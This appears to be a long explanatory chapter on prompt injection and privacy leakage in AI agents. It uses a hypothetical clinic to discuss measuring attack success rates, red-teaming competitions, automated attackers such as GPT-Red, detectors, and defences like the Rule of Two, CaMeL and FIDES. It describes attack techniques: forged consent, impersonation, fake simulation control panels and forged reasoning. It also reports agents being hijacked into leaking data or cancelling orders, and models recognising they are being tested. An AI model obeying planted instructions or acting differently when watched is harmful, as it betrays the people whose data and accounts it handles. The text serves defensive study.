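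The model may not be much of an obstacle either. *MemArena* (2026) could not measure how much impersonation helps against two small open models, because they disclosed 94–99% of the protected facts even to people who hadn't lied.

Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, had one agent try to get a person's secrets out of another by email and chat, while a stronger model improved the tactics of each side in turn. Their score runs from 0% if nothing leaks to 100% if everything leaks in the defending agent's first action. In five scenarios that they chose because little leaked at first, the contest went as follows:

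| Attacker's tactic | Defender's instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | Basic | 3.4% |
| Invent consent and urgency | Basic | 76.0% |
| Invent consent and urgency | Get explicit consent from the person concerned | 2.5% |
| Pose as that person and give consent | Get explicit consent from the person concerned | 42.2% |
| Pose as that person and give consent | Verify the sender at each step, and contact the person if necessary | 7.1% |

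The impersonation was crude, because the attacker sent the false consent from its own email account. It also worked outside the simulation, where GPT-5.1, running in OpenAI's Atlas browser with a live Outlook account, accepted the forged consent and disclosed a mental-health diagnosis in three of five trials. Five trials are too few for a reliable rate, and newer models may do better. But the final set of instructions protected weaker models less well, which suggests that the harness, not the model, should check identity.

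The one questioning an agent may also be software. In *The Interlocutor Effect*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) told four older models that they were answering either a person or an AI agent. In health-care scenarios designed to draw out private data, the models leaked it in 59% of replies when told they were answering a person and 83% when told they were answering an agent. The effect was weaker in some models, and GPT-4o also leaked more to a human engineer, so a technical setting may matter as much as whether the listener is a machine.

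A filter for sensitive data wouldn't solve Brook Street's problem. Blocking drug names would stop the agent from answering Keane himself, and the filter would still miss what a listener can infer, for instance from Keane's Tuesdays at the psychiatric clinic. Whether the agent should say something can also depend on who said it first, which a filter can't tell if it reads only the outgoing sentence. For example, under a privacy checklist for call-centre staff in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), a worker may confirm a date of birth after the caller gives it but must never volunteer it.

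To answer the caller properly, the agent would need to know several things that aren't in Keane's medical notes:

| What the agent needs to know | Why it matters here | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is calling | She knows facts about Keane but isn't his wife | A code sent to a phone that his wife registered in advance |
| What Keane allows her to hear | He mentioned a divorce, so an old permission may be out of date | A permission in his record, with a date and a list of topics |
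| What the answer implies | The place and time of an appointment can reveal a diagnosis | Someone's judgement, or a rule for each clinic |
| Why she is asking | A wife may need to drive him home, or may want evidence for a custody case | Usually only her word |

Ordinary access control can handle the caller's identity and Keane's permission if the harness checks both before the model sees his record. In *GateMem*'s medical scenarios, a relative may learn the practical details of an appointment but not test results or medication. The harness could enforce this by giving the model only those details. It would still need a separate rule for the psychiatric clinic, and these checks wouldn't reveal what a genuine wife meant to do with the answer.

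Access control is even weaker when Keane asks the agent to write to his landlord. Keane and his agent are both allowed to see his whole record, and the landlord never logs in, so the system has no unauthorised reader to refuse. The harness could restrict what the agent reads for each task, but someone would first have to decide which parts of the record the agent needs for a letter to a landlord.

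If the agent can't verify the woman on the phone, even refusing with "I can't discuss Mr Keane's treatment" confirms that he is a patient. The agent could instead tell every unverified caller, whatever name they ask about, that it can't say whether someone is a patient, and offer to take a message. Staff could then ring Keane on the number in his record. If the caller really is his wife, waiting to drive him home, she would have to wait for that call.

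## How resistance to injection is measured and what the numbers mean

If Brook Street discusses Keane only with callers who can read back a code sent to a registered phone, the harness applies that rule the same way every time. A model's resistance to planted text is less consistent, so the same email can fail on Monday and work on Tuesday. After their public hijacking competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of the successful attacks on the same models, and many failed the second time.

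Developers measure resistance to injection by attacking a model thousands of times and publishing the share of attacks that work, called the attack success rate. These rates are hard to compare because the tests count different things and use different attackers. In September 2026, Anthropic reported rates from zero to nearly 57% for a single model, Claude Fable 5.1, and each figure is accurate for its own test.

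### Attempts, scenarios and repeated tries

A scenario specifies the user's task, where the attacker's text appears, and which action counts as a successful attack. Suppose researchers attack Brook Street's agent 200 times in each of 40 scenarios, and 80 of the 8,000 attempts work. The success rate per attempt is 1%. The success rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. That rate is 2.5% if all 80 successes came from one scenario, but 100% if two attempts worked in every scenario.

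Researchers also report the chance that an attacker who tries $k$ times succeeds at least once. The calculation for the stranger with fifty emails works for any number of attempts, provided that every attempt has the same chance $p$ of working and no attempt affects another:

$$P_k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

Fable 5.1 makes a good worked example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the collection of test results that the company published with the model, covers 7,124 runs in which the agent met an attack from a standard set. Five attacks succeeded, so

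$$p = \frac{5}{7124} \approx 0.0007 \quad\text{and}\quad P_{15} = 1 - (1 - p)^{15} \approx 0.0105.$$

That is about 0.07% per attempt. The formula gives 0.7% after ten attempts and 1.0% after 15, which match the figures Anthropic reports.

The match doesn't show that the attempts were independent, because with a $p$ this small the formula gives almost the same answer as multiplying $p$ by 15, and only strongly linked attempts would change the result much. Independence is easier to check at higher success rates. In November 2025 a single strong attack got past Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate was 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100, compared with the 38% and 99% the formula would give.

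The most likely reason is that scenarios differ. If an attack has a 10% chance of success per attempt in half of the scenarios and no chance in the other half, the average is 5% per attempt. After ten attempts the attacker has succeeded in about 33% of scenarios, and after 100 attempts in 50%, which further attempts can't raise. The formula assumes that repeated attempts eventually succeed in every scenario, so it overstates the danger in the scenarios that the model handles well.

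An earlier test of Claude Opus 4.6 fits this pattern. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the agent operated a computer through its screen. At that rate, the formula makes success almost certain within 25 attempts, but the reported success rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Anthropic's current test of this kind has 14 scenarios, and 11 and 8 out of 14 give exactly those percentages, so in three scenarios all 200 attempts probably failed even without safeguards.

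The formula's estimate can also be too low, because attackers learn from failure. Someone who sees why the first ten emails didn't work may write a much better eleventh. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, but they jumped suddenly for several models, possibly when contestants found a strategy that worked and reused it.

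The relevant rate depends on the attacker. If someone is targeting Brook Street in particular and can write every day, the rate per scenario or after many attempts is more relevant. The rate per attempt matters more for a criminal who sends one email to each of a thousand clinics. At a rate of 0.07%, there is about an even chance that at least one of the thousand agents is hijacked, assuming they fail independently. The harm would depend on what that agent is allowed to do.

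### Ready-made attacks and attackers who adapt

The easiest way to test a model's resistance to injection is to collect attacks once and run them on every new model. All models then face the same test, and anyone can repeat it. But the attacks stay the same while models change, and developers can train against attacks they have seen.

In early 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, tested an agent against a public set of ready-made attacks, and the strongest hijacked it 11% of the time. The institute's staff then wrote new attacks for the same agent, and the best of those succeeded 81% of the time. The model was the same in both tests, so the 11% figure was mostly due to the age of the attacks.

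In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. As the title suggests, this happens because defenders test against existing attacks, and attackers can study the defence once it is published.

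The results of testing with ready-made attacks also depend on which model the attacks first worked on. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from their competition and ran them against every model. Attacks that had succeeded against the open model Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but the 44 attacks in the set that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81% of the time on the other models. A test set built mostly from attacks on weak models would therefore make a strong model look almost invulnerable.

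Adding new attacks to a benchmark can change a model's score a lot. Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, maintains a benchmark drawn from it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% against Claude Opus 5 and 2.8% against Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's September results, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added, the rates were 4.8% and 6.5%. Anthropic had also changed the test conditions, with an older model now answering some of the requests, so the new attacks may not explain the whole rise.

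Anthropic reports benchmark scores only for models that participants did not target in the competitions, since attacks written against a model work better on it than on others. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also means that Fable 5.1's 1.0% comes from attacks that nobody designed for it. A criminal who worked on that model for a month might succeed more often.

On the September benchmark, the best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, gave way to injection 9.2% of the time after 15 attempts, and most others gave way between 24% and 53% of the time. Anthropic published these figures, which cover its own product, but Gray Swan ran the test.

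### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The benchmark came from a competition called the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools such as email or a shop's ordering system, in 15 it wrote code, and in eight it operated a computer through its screen. The models had made-up names so that contestants couldn't pick a company to attack.

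Contestants wrote text, saw how the agent responded, and could change the text and try again. When an attack looked successful, they submitted it for judging. After the organisers removed duplicates, there were 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes.

Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by attempts, which gives an average success rate of 3.2%. Dividing by submissions would have given 12.8%. Attempts are the better choice because contestants submitted mainly the attacks that already seemed to work. But the arena's rate can be compared with another test's only if both use the same denominator.

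The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold difference. The gap is much smaller when measured by scenario. Contestants hijacked Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Opus 4.5 was far harder to hijack, but with about 12,000 attempts they still succeeded in 13 of the 37.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between attack success rates and scores on a test of graduate-level science, and it could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi. Differences between model families were larger, which suggests that a developer's training methods matter more than the model's general ability.

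Attacks were easier in the arena because contestants saw the conversation up to the point where their text would appear, knew the exact action they had to cause, and could try again at once. A stranger who writes to Brook Street doesn't know which model the practice uses, what Ruth Adler will ask it to do, or what the other emails in her inbox contain. In the scenario where the agent hid a deadline email, for example, a real attacker would first have had to learn that the email existed.

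Dziemian and colleagues go too far in concluding that their rates are an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single exchange. Contestants had more information than a criminal would have, but they didn't have unlimited skill or time, and a few skilled people produced much of the result. One person produced a whole family of nearly identical attacks, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel and worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If that person hadn't entered, several models would have looked safer.

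Four months after the paper, OpenAI reported results from a better attacker. The company rebuilt the arena's scenarios and ran an AI attacker against GPT-5.1, one of the models in the competition. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the AI attacker succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human contestants. The arena's figures are therefore an upper bound only for attackers about as good as the people who took part.

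The competition also tested models that are now old (Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and their contemporaries), and the organisers switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of them to make the comparison even. When they reran the 2,679 attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against its predecessor. The absolute rates are therefore out of date, but success probably still varies between attempts and scenarios, and a few good attackers probably still have a large effect.

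### One model with very different scores

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in four settings and against several attackers. "Detectors" in the table are separate programs that inspect what a tool returns and flag text that looks like a planted instruction.

| Test | Attacks | Result without detectors | Result with detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | 1,804 ready-made attacks from the competitions | 0.1% after one attempt, 1.0% after 15 | Not reported |
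| Coding, 40 scenarios | Trained attacker, 200 attempts each | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, same 40 scenarios | Stronger trained attacker, 200 attempts each | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
| Operating a computer, 14 scenarios | Trained attacker, 200 attempts each | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
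| Browsing, 110 scenarios | Attacks written against an older Claude model, 10 attempts each | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | None, with a further check on actions |

The trained attacker is Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks by trial and error, with some help from people. It practises on the same scenarios that the test uses, which no real attacker could do. Anthropic calls this a "highly permissive threat model" and treats the 56.87% as a stress test result. That seems fair, but the result still shows that ready-made sets miss some attacks on coding agents. In the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on the same model in coding scenarios worked 0.3% of the time after 15 attempts.

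No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so it accounts for none of the 56.87%. Fable's filters block risky requests about cybersecurity, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those instead. In the stronger test, the filters sent about 64% of requests to Opus 4.8. Every successful attack was among these, so nearly nine in ten of the attacks Opus 4.8 handled must have succeeded.

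The filters are meant to stop people from using Fable to break into computers, not to stop injection. But a planted instruction that tells a coding agent to steal a password can look like hacking, so the filter sends the request to a model that is easier to fool. With the weaker version of Shade, 95% of requests ended up at Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

The perfect record on the 2,826 requests is less reassuring than it looks, for two reasons. First, the filters let through the requests that looked least like hacking. Those may also have been the milder attacks, so Fable 5.1 may never have faced the worst ones. Second, Gray Swan trained the original Shade against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the newer ones. If it trained the stronger version the same way, that version was trained against models like Opus 4.8 but not against Fable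 5.1. An attacker trained against Fable 5.1 might have had some success.

The older model handled 23% of the runs with ready-made attacks. One of its 1,653 runs ended in a successful attack, compared with four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled. Using the older model ruined the other score but didn't change this one, because ready-made attacks rarely worked on either model.

Anthropic is right to report the combined figure, because users get the whole product, including the replacement model. A business that runs a coding agent on Fable 5.1 should worry about the 56.87% or the 12.80%. A clinic whose agent reads email should probably look at the results for tools and browsing. Neither can read its own risk directly from these percentages, since nobody knows how often real attackers will try or how skilled they will be.

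### Training a model against an automated attacker

Developers improve resistance mainly by showing a model many attacks during training and rewarding it when it ignores the planted instruction and finishes the user's task. Finding enough good attacks is difficult because red-teamers, the people paid to attack a model, work slowly and tend to reuse the kinds of attacks they know.

OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models, and keeps it for internal use. In the training method, which the company calls self-play, GPT-Red and a group of defending models train at the same time on simulated tasks. In each task, GPT-Red controls one thing an outsider might control, such as the body of an email, part of a file or a banner on a web page. It earns a reward if its text makes a defender fail, and the defenders earn a reward for resisting and still completing the task. As the defenders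 improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks.

The 84% against GPT-5.1 came from scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't seen in training. OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy of the agent, then attacked the real one. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new product worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

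OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released in the summer of 2026. That model failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. An early version of GPT-Red had rediscovered the forged-reasoning trick that Ye and colleagues studied. Such attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model can score well on injection tests by refusing more requests or by ignoring everything it reads. OpenAI checked for this and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's general abilities were unaffected and that it didn't refuse more legitimate requests. A clinic needs a model that passes both checks, because its agent still has to act on a specialist's email asking for an X-ray.

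The 0.05% needs the same caution as other low scores, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol learned from GPT-Red and so already knew its style of attack. OpenAI ran the test in settings that neither model had trained on, which guards against memorising but not against this familiarity. The figure also covers only direct injections. Indirect injections are the worry for an agent that reads a stranger's email. OpenAI reports that fewer than 3% of these succeed against its latest model on several older benchmarks, but it considers those benchmarks too easy.

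OpenAI found new kinds of attack each time it gave GPT-Red more computing power, then trained its models to resist them. This is good reason to expect further progress, but also to doubt that every kind of attack has been found. An attacker with similar resources could run the same process against a finished model, whose defenses wouldn't improve until its developer released an update.

### Detectors and what they miss

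A developer can also add a detector without changing the model. Anthropic's detectors, called prompt injection probes, scan what a tool returns, such as a web page or an email, before the model acts on it. Anthropic's "auto mode" adds a second piece of software that checks each action the model proposes and blocks dangerous ones, so an attacker has to get past both.

In the stronger coding test, detectors lowered the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80% of attempts. The number of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked fell only from 38 to 36 out of 40. An attacker who has 200 tries at each scenario can still get past a detector that stops three-quarters of otherwise successful attacks, though it takes longer.

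Anthropic writes that an attack would have to defeat the two layers of auto mode "independently". It is tempting to multiply the failure rates of several defences, so that a model that fails 10% of the time behind a detector that misses 10% gives 1%. That works only if the attacks that fool the model are no better than others at fooling the detector. Anthropic's coding results, which pair a model with a detector, suggest that this can be badly wrong:

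| Model (with reasoning on) | Success without detectors | Success with detectors | Share of successful attacks that detectors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 20% |
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 23% |
| Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39% |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 81% |

The last column is the third divided by the second, and it is approximate because the figures come from separate runs. The detectors stopped four in five attacks that would have worked on Opus 5, but only one in five on Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 without detectors resisted attacks about as well as Opus 5 with them. One plausible explanation is that Sonnet 5 already resisted the obvious attacks, so the ones that still worked were subtle enough to get past a detector too. If so, detectors help least on models that already resist injection well.

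These tables count only attacks, so they don't show how often the detectors block harmless text. In an office, such a false alarm might hold back a patient's letter. Detectors also can't settle cases that depend on what the user wanted, like the paired emails of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, because the email doesn't contain that information.

### Six thousand emails and no leak

Laboratory tests let the attacker see far more than a stranger would. In June 2026 Willison reported on a public challenge closer to real conditions. People sent an AI agent about 6,000 emails trying to make it reveal a secret, and none succeeded.

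If every email had the same chance $p$ of working, the probability that all 6,000 would fail is $(1-p)^{6000}$. That falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 0.0005, so the result is good evidence that emails like the ones people sent work less than once in 2,000 tries. At Fable 5.1's benchmark rate of 0.07%, the expected number of successes would have been about four.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the benchmark, however, because its 1,804 attacks were picked from a much larger number for having worked on several models, while anyone could enter the email challenge, including people trying injection for the first time. Emails from one person also tend to resemble each other, so 6,000 emails contain fewer than 6,000 separate ideas. The challenge result is useful for judging the risk from casual attackers, the kind most small businesses are likely to face, but much less useful for judging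 the risk from someone with GPT-Red.

### The newest models, and whether browser injection "may" be solved

Both leading developers replaced their best models in November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra. The September scores may not hold for the new models.

In early testing, Fable 5.2's filters blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1's, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which accounted for every success of the stronger coding attacker, so sending it fewer requests should mean fewer successful attacks. But Anthropic measured the drop in ordinary use, and requests that contain planted hacking instructions may still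 trigger the filter most of the time.

Fable 5.2 also stated more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found the same tendency in GPT-6.2 Astra. A model that recognises a staged inbox in an injection test may be warier there than in Adler's real one. It could also be less wary, if it concludes that nothing in a test can do harm. Either way, a low score would be a weaker guide to daily use. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2's resistance to jailbreaks had declined, and it had to adjust when the models refuse. Jailbreaks are a different problem from injection, but the decline shows that a new model can be worse than the old one at something its developer had already trained for.

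The most optimistic recent claim came from The Decoder, which wrote that Claude Opus 5 "may" have solved browser-based prompt injection after no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios. This was news partly because OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved. No attack succeeded against Opus 5, Fable 5.1 or Sonnet 5 in Anthropic's September test of 110 scenarios.

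The 0% results depend on auto mode. Without it, attacks worked on Opus 5 in 3.7% of cases in the earlier test and on Fable 5.1 in 2.64% of attempts in the later one. (Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, always runs the detectors, so its users would never face exactly that condition.) The score is therefore for the whole product, and a company that builds its own browser agent on Opus 5 without similar safeguards shouldn't expect to match it.

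The small number of scenarios also limits the claim. Fable 5.1 faced 1,100 attempts, but these were ten similar tries at each of 110 scenarios. By the same reasoning as for the 6,000 emails, zero failures in 110 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.7% of scenarios. In the same test, one attack got past auto mode on Fable 5 after the filters had passed the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes every successful attack in the test as low in severity.

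The test's main weakness is that nobody adapted the attacks to auto mode. Skilled red-teamers wrote them while working against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on later models. Anthropic warns in the same document that fixed sets of attacks can give "a false sense of security", and Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-perfect scores often fail once someone studies them.

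However, the trained attacker that practised directly on computer-use scenarios, which are similar to browsing, succeeded against Fable 5.1 in only two of 2,800 attempts, even without the second check on actions. This makes it plausible that a browser agent with auto mode would resist a determined attacker fairly well.

Anthropic has shown that attacks which worked on its own model a few generations ago now fail against its full product, a large improvement on 2025. This does not yet show that injection is solved. To support that claim, a test would have to let an attacker train against the browser agent with auto mode switched on, and the attacker would have to fail. Even that test would cover only planted text. The fake clicks that could start a task in Claude for Chrome needed no planted text, so no injection benchmark would have caught them.

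## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

A model that resists nearly every attack will still sometimes fail, so Brook Street has to decide what its agent could do when that happens. The practice can set limits in the harness, which hold even if the model is hijacked. For example, the harness can block a hijacked model's request to send the patient list to a stranger.

### Why the model's judgement isn't enough

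The argument for limiting what a hijacked agent can do is that some attacks will succeed, attackers can try often or against many people at once, and some of the harm can't be undone. If all three are true, safety shouldn't depend on the model's judgement alone.

Few developers dispute that some attacks will succeed. When Anthropic reduced the success rate of its own browser attacks to about 1% in November 2025, it wrote that this "still represents meaningful risk". The best objection to this view is that success rates have fallen a long way since then. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attack tests on agents with no added defences. The attacks succeeded in 1.5% of them against Claude Fable 5 and in none against GPT-5.5. But the attacks were ready-made, and the researchers warn that a zero may reflect the benchmark rather than immunity.

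The total number of hijackings also falls only if the success rate drops faster than the use of agents grows. A tenfold drop in the success rate leaves the total unchanged if ten times as many clinics have bought agents.

Another objection is that people notice repeated attempts. If one sender wrote to Brook Street fifty times, someone at the front desk would probably block the address. A realistic attacker also can't see how the agent responded, as He and colleagues point out, and so learns little from each failure. These points are a good answer to the worry about one persistent stranger, but a poor one when the same email goes to ten thousand clinics, because each clinic sees a single odd message. A company that hosts all those agents might spot the pattern, unless the attacker varied the wording.

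The premise about harm is true of only some actions. Brook Street could restore a wrecked calendar from a backup, but it couldn't take back a patient list sent to a stranger. So the argument supports strict limits on sending records, making payments and deleting data, and much looser ones on sorting mail.

Limits make agents less useful. Willison quotes a 2025 paper on secure designs, which says that its patterns "explicitly prevent [agents] from solving arbitrary tasks". But a clinic only needs an agent that can do the clinic's work, and some designs come much closer to that than others.

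### Permissions, sandboxes and outbound traffic

Least privilege is the rule that a program should get only the access its task requires. To draft replies to the overnight email, Brook Street's agent needs to read messages that arrived since six last night, read the calendar and save drafts. It doesn't need to search every patient record. The mail server can issue a credential that covers only those actions and expires at noon, as NIST recommends. Someone who finds the credential in a log that evening can't use it. The expiry doesn't help against an attack at nine in the morning, when the agent is using the credential.

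Choosing the permissions for each task by hand is tedious, so some researchers have a model do it. Their defence, Tool Filter, asks the model at the start which tools the task needs and removes the rest. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) counted 20 successful attacks with the filter and 152 without it. But the filter can remove tools the agent needs when a task's later steps depend on what it finds along the way. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested such tasks, and an agent running GPT-4o completed 53% of them with all its tools and 8% with the filter.

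Isolation limits what an agent's code can access on the computer where it runs. The usual method is a sandbox, a closed environment that contains only the files and programs the task needs. The security company Sophos reports that OpenClaw, an agent program, can run each session's tool calls in a separate container. Users have to turn this on, and OpenClaw's documentation calls it "not a perfect security boundary". Another product, nono, has the operating system enforce a list of permitted files and keeps credentials out of the agent's memory, so a hijacked agent can't read them. A sandbox doesn't protect the accounts the agent is allowed to use, so an agent with permission to send mail can still send mail the user didn't want.

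Outbound traffic control limits the harness to a list of approved addresses. EchoLeak showed that whoever writes the list has to check whether each approved site passes data on.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the three conditions for exfiltration into a rule for designers. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input
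- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it changes state or communicates externally

An agent that needs all three properties should run only if a person or some other reliable check supervises it. The third property is broader than its counterpart in Willison's trifecta because it includes changes such as cancelling an appointment, so the rule covers sabotage as well as theft.

Meta discusses an email assistant much like Brook Street's, with options close to those the practice had when it tried removing one condition. One difference is that Meta's assistant may write to trusted recipients by itself and needs a person to check only its other drafts. An agent may also change its properties partway through its work. For example, it might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate, and only then open internal files.

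The rule counts properties per session, assuming that a new session starts with an empty context. Long-term memory breaks that assumption, because text from Monday's email can return in Tuesday's prompt. Brook Street would have to treat any memory that came from an email as untrustworthy input.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives a mathematical version of the same idea with a computer-checked proof. Suppose that when the agent first reads outside text, the harness permanently removes every tool an injection could call. Dongol proves that the agent then leaks nothing beyond what an agent that never obeys planted text would leak. The proof covers only leaks, not other kinds of hijacking. It also assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single tool call and that the timing of the model's obedience doesn't depend on the private data.

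The harness acts too late if it removes the sending tool after the agent reads the email, even if the agent has not yet opened the patient records, because the agent's memory may already hold something private. Removing the tool is also a serious limitation, since Brook Street's agent could no longer answer an email it had read. The theorem does not account for this loss. Dongol notes that an agent passes the test even if the harness denies every call it makes.

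### One model plans and another reads

Willison proposed a less drastic design in April 2023. A planner model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives outside text. A separate reader model handles the outside text and has no tools. The reader puts its answer in a variable, a named container that the planner can pass to a tool without reading its contents.

Suppose Adler asks the agent to send a referral letter to the consultant whose address is in last week's meeting notes. The planner decides to fetch the notes, have the reader extract the address, and send the letter there. Nothing in the notes can make the planner do anything else. But if someone has planted a false address in the notes, the reader may extract that one, and the planner will then send the letter there.

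Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found this flaw and built CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", to fix it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

1. The planner sees the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task in a restricted form of the Python language.
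2. An interpreter, which is part of the harness, runs the program. When a step involves outside text, the interpreter gives the text to the reader and asks for an answer in a fixed form, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter attaches a label to every value. The label lists the value's sources and the people who may read it. A value worked out from other values inherits their labels.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a rule for that tool. The rule looks at the inputs and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

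A typical rule lets the agent send an email only if the recipient's address is trusted. The address in Adler's task came from notes that someone else could have edited, so the harness would ask Adler before sending the email.

### FIDES and its labels

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first. Every piece of data carries a label with two parts: $t$, which is either trusted or untrusted, and $R$, the set of people allowed to read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the harness combines their labels:

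$$(t_1, R_1) \sqcup (t_2, R_2) = (t_1 \sqcup t_2,\; R_1 \cap R_2).$$

The result is untrusted if either piece was untrusted, and only people who could read both pieces may read it.

Two rules use these labels. The trusted-action rule allows a tool call only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to make it. The permitted-flow rule allows a message only if every recipient is in the set $R$ for the data in the message. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Microsoft, applies the trusted-action rule to actions with consequences, such as a payment, and allows a tool that sends data out to run if either rule holds. This makes sense because the user can choose to send something to a new person, while a message prompted by a stranger's text can go only to people already entitled to the data.

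FIDES hides a tool's result in a variable if reading it would make the label on the planner's context stricter. The planner may open the variable, but then its whole context takes on the stricter label and it can no longer use some tools. The planner can also ask the reader model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. A yes-or-no answer has very little room for an attacker's instructions, so an operator can write a rule that lets the agent act on it.

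### The patient list

Adler asks Brook Street's agent to answer the overnight appointment requests. In one email, a stranger says that an audit requires the full patient list. Suppose the planner opens the email and treats the claim as true.

| What the agent does | Trust label on its context | Who may read the context |
|---|---|---|
| Receives Adler's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Opens the stranger's email | Untrusted | The stranger and Adler |
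| Fetches the patient list | Untrusted | Adler |
| Tries to send the list to the stranger | The harness refuses | The harness refuses |

The harness lets the agent fetch the list because reading it has no effect outside the practice. The list is for staff only, and Adler is the only person on the staff who may read the email, so only Adler may read anything that combines the two. The attempt to send the list to the stranger then breaks both rules, because an untrusted email influenced the decision and the stranger isn't a permitted reader. The rules block the attack even if nobody recognises it as one. In CaMeL the attack would have failed earlier, because a program for answering appointment requests has no step that fetches the patient list.

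An hour later the diabetes clinic at the local hospital emails to ask for a list of the patients it shares with Brook Street. Adler tells the agent to handle the request. The planner has to open the email to find out what the clinic wants, so its context becomes untrusted. The planner fetches the staff-only list and tries to send it. The harness refuses again, for the same reasons, although Adler wants the list sent and the clinic needs it to treat people.

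Adler could approve that one message. The practice could also add the clinic to the permitted readers of those patients' records, so that the permitted-flow rule would let the list through. A planted email might later make the agent send the clinic those records when nobody needed them, but the agent still couldn't send them to a stranger.

### What the labels leave open

The rules limit where data goes and which actions the agent takes, but they don't ensure that what the agent reads is true. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email containing instructions for the model reading it to produce an empty summary. The planner breaks no rules and no data leaks, but the user still doesn't get a useful summary.

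FIDES also guarantees only what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, meaning the agent won't copy private data to someone who shouldn't have it. An observer may still infer something about that data from which tools the agent calls and in what order. If FIDES blocked these indirect flows too, an agent that had read anything private could do almost nothing that outsiders might see.

Both systems trust the user's request and the tool descriptions, so they don't protect against a malicious tool description. They also need correct labels. Costa and colleagues assumed that an email's readers are its sender and recipients, which is sensible but misses anyone who got a forwarded copy.

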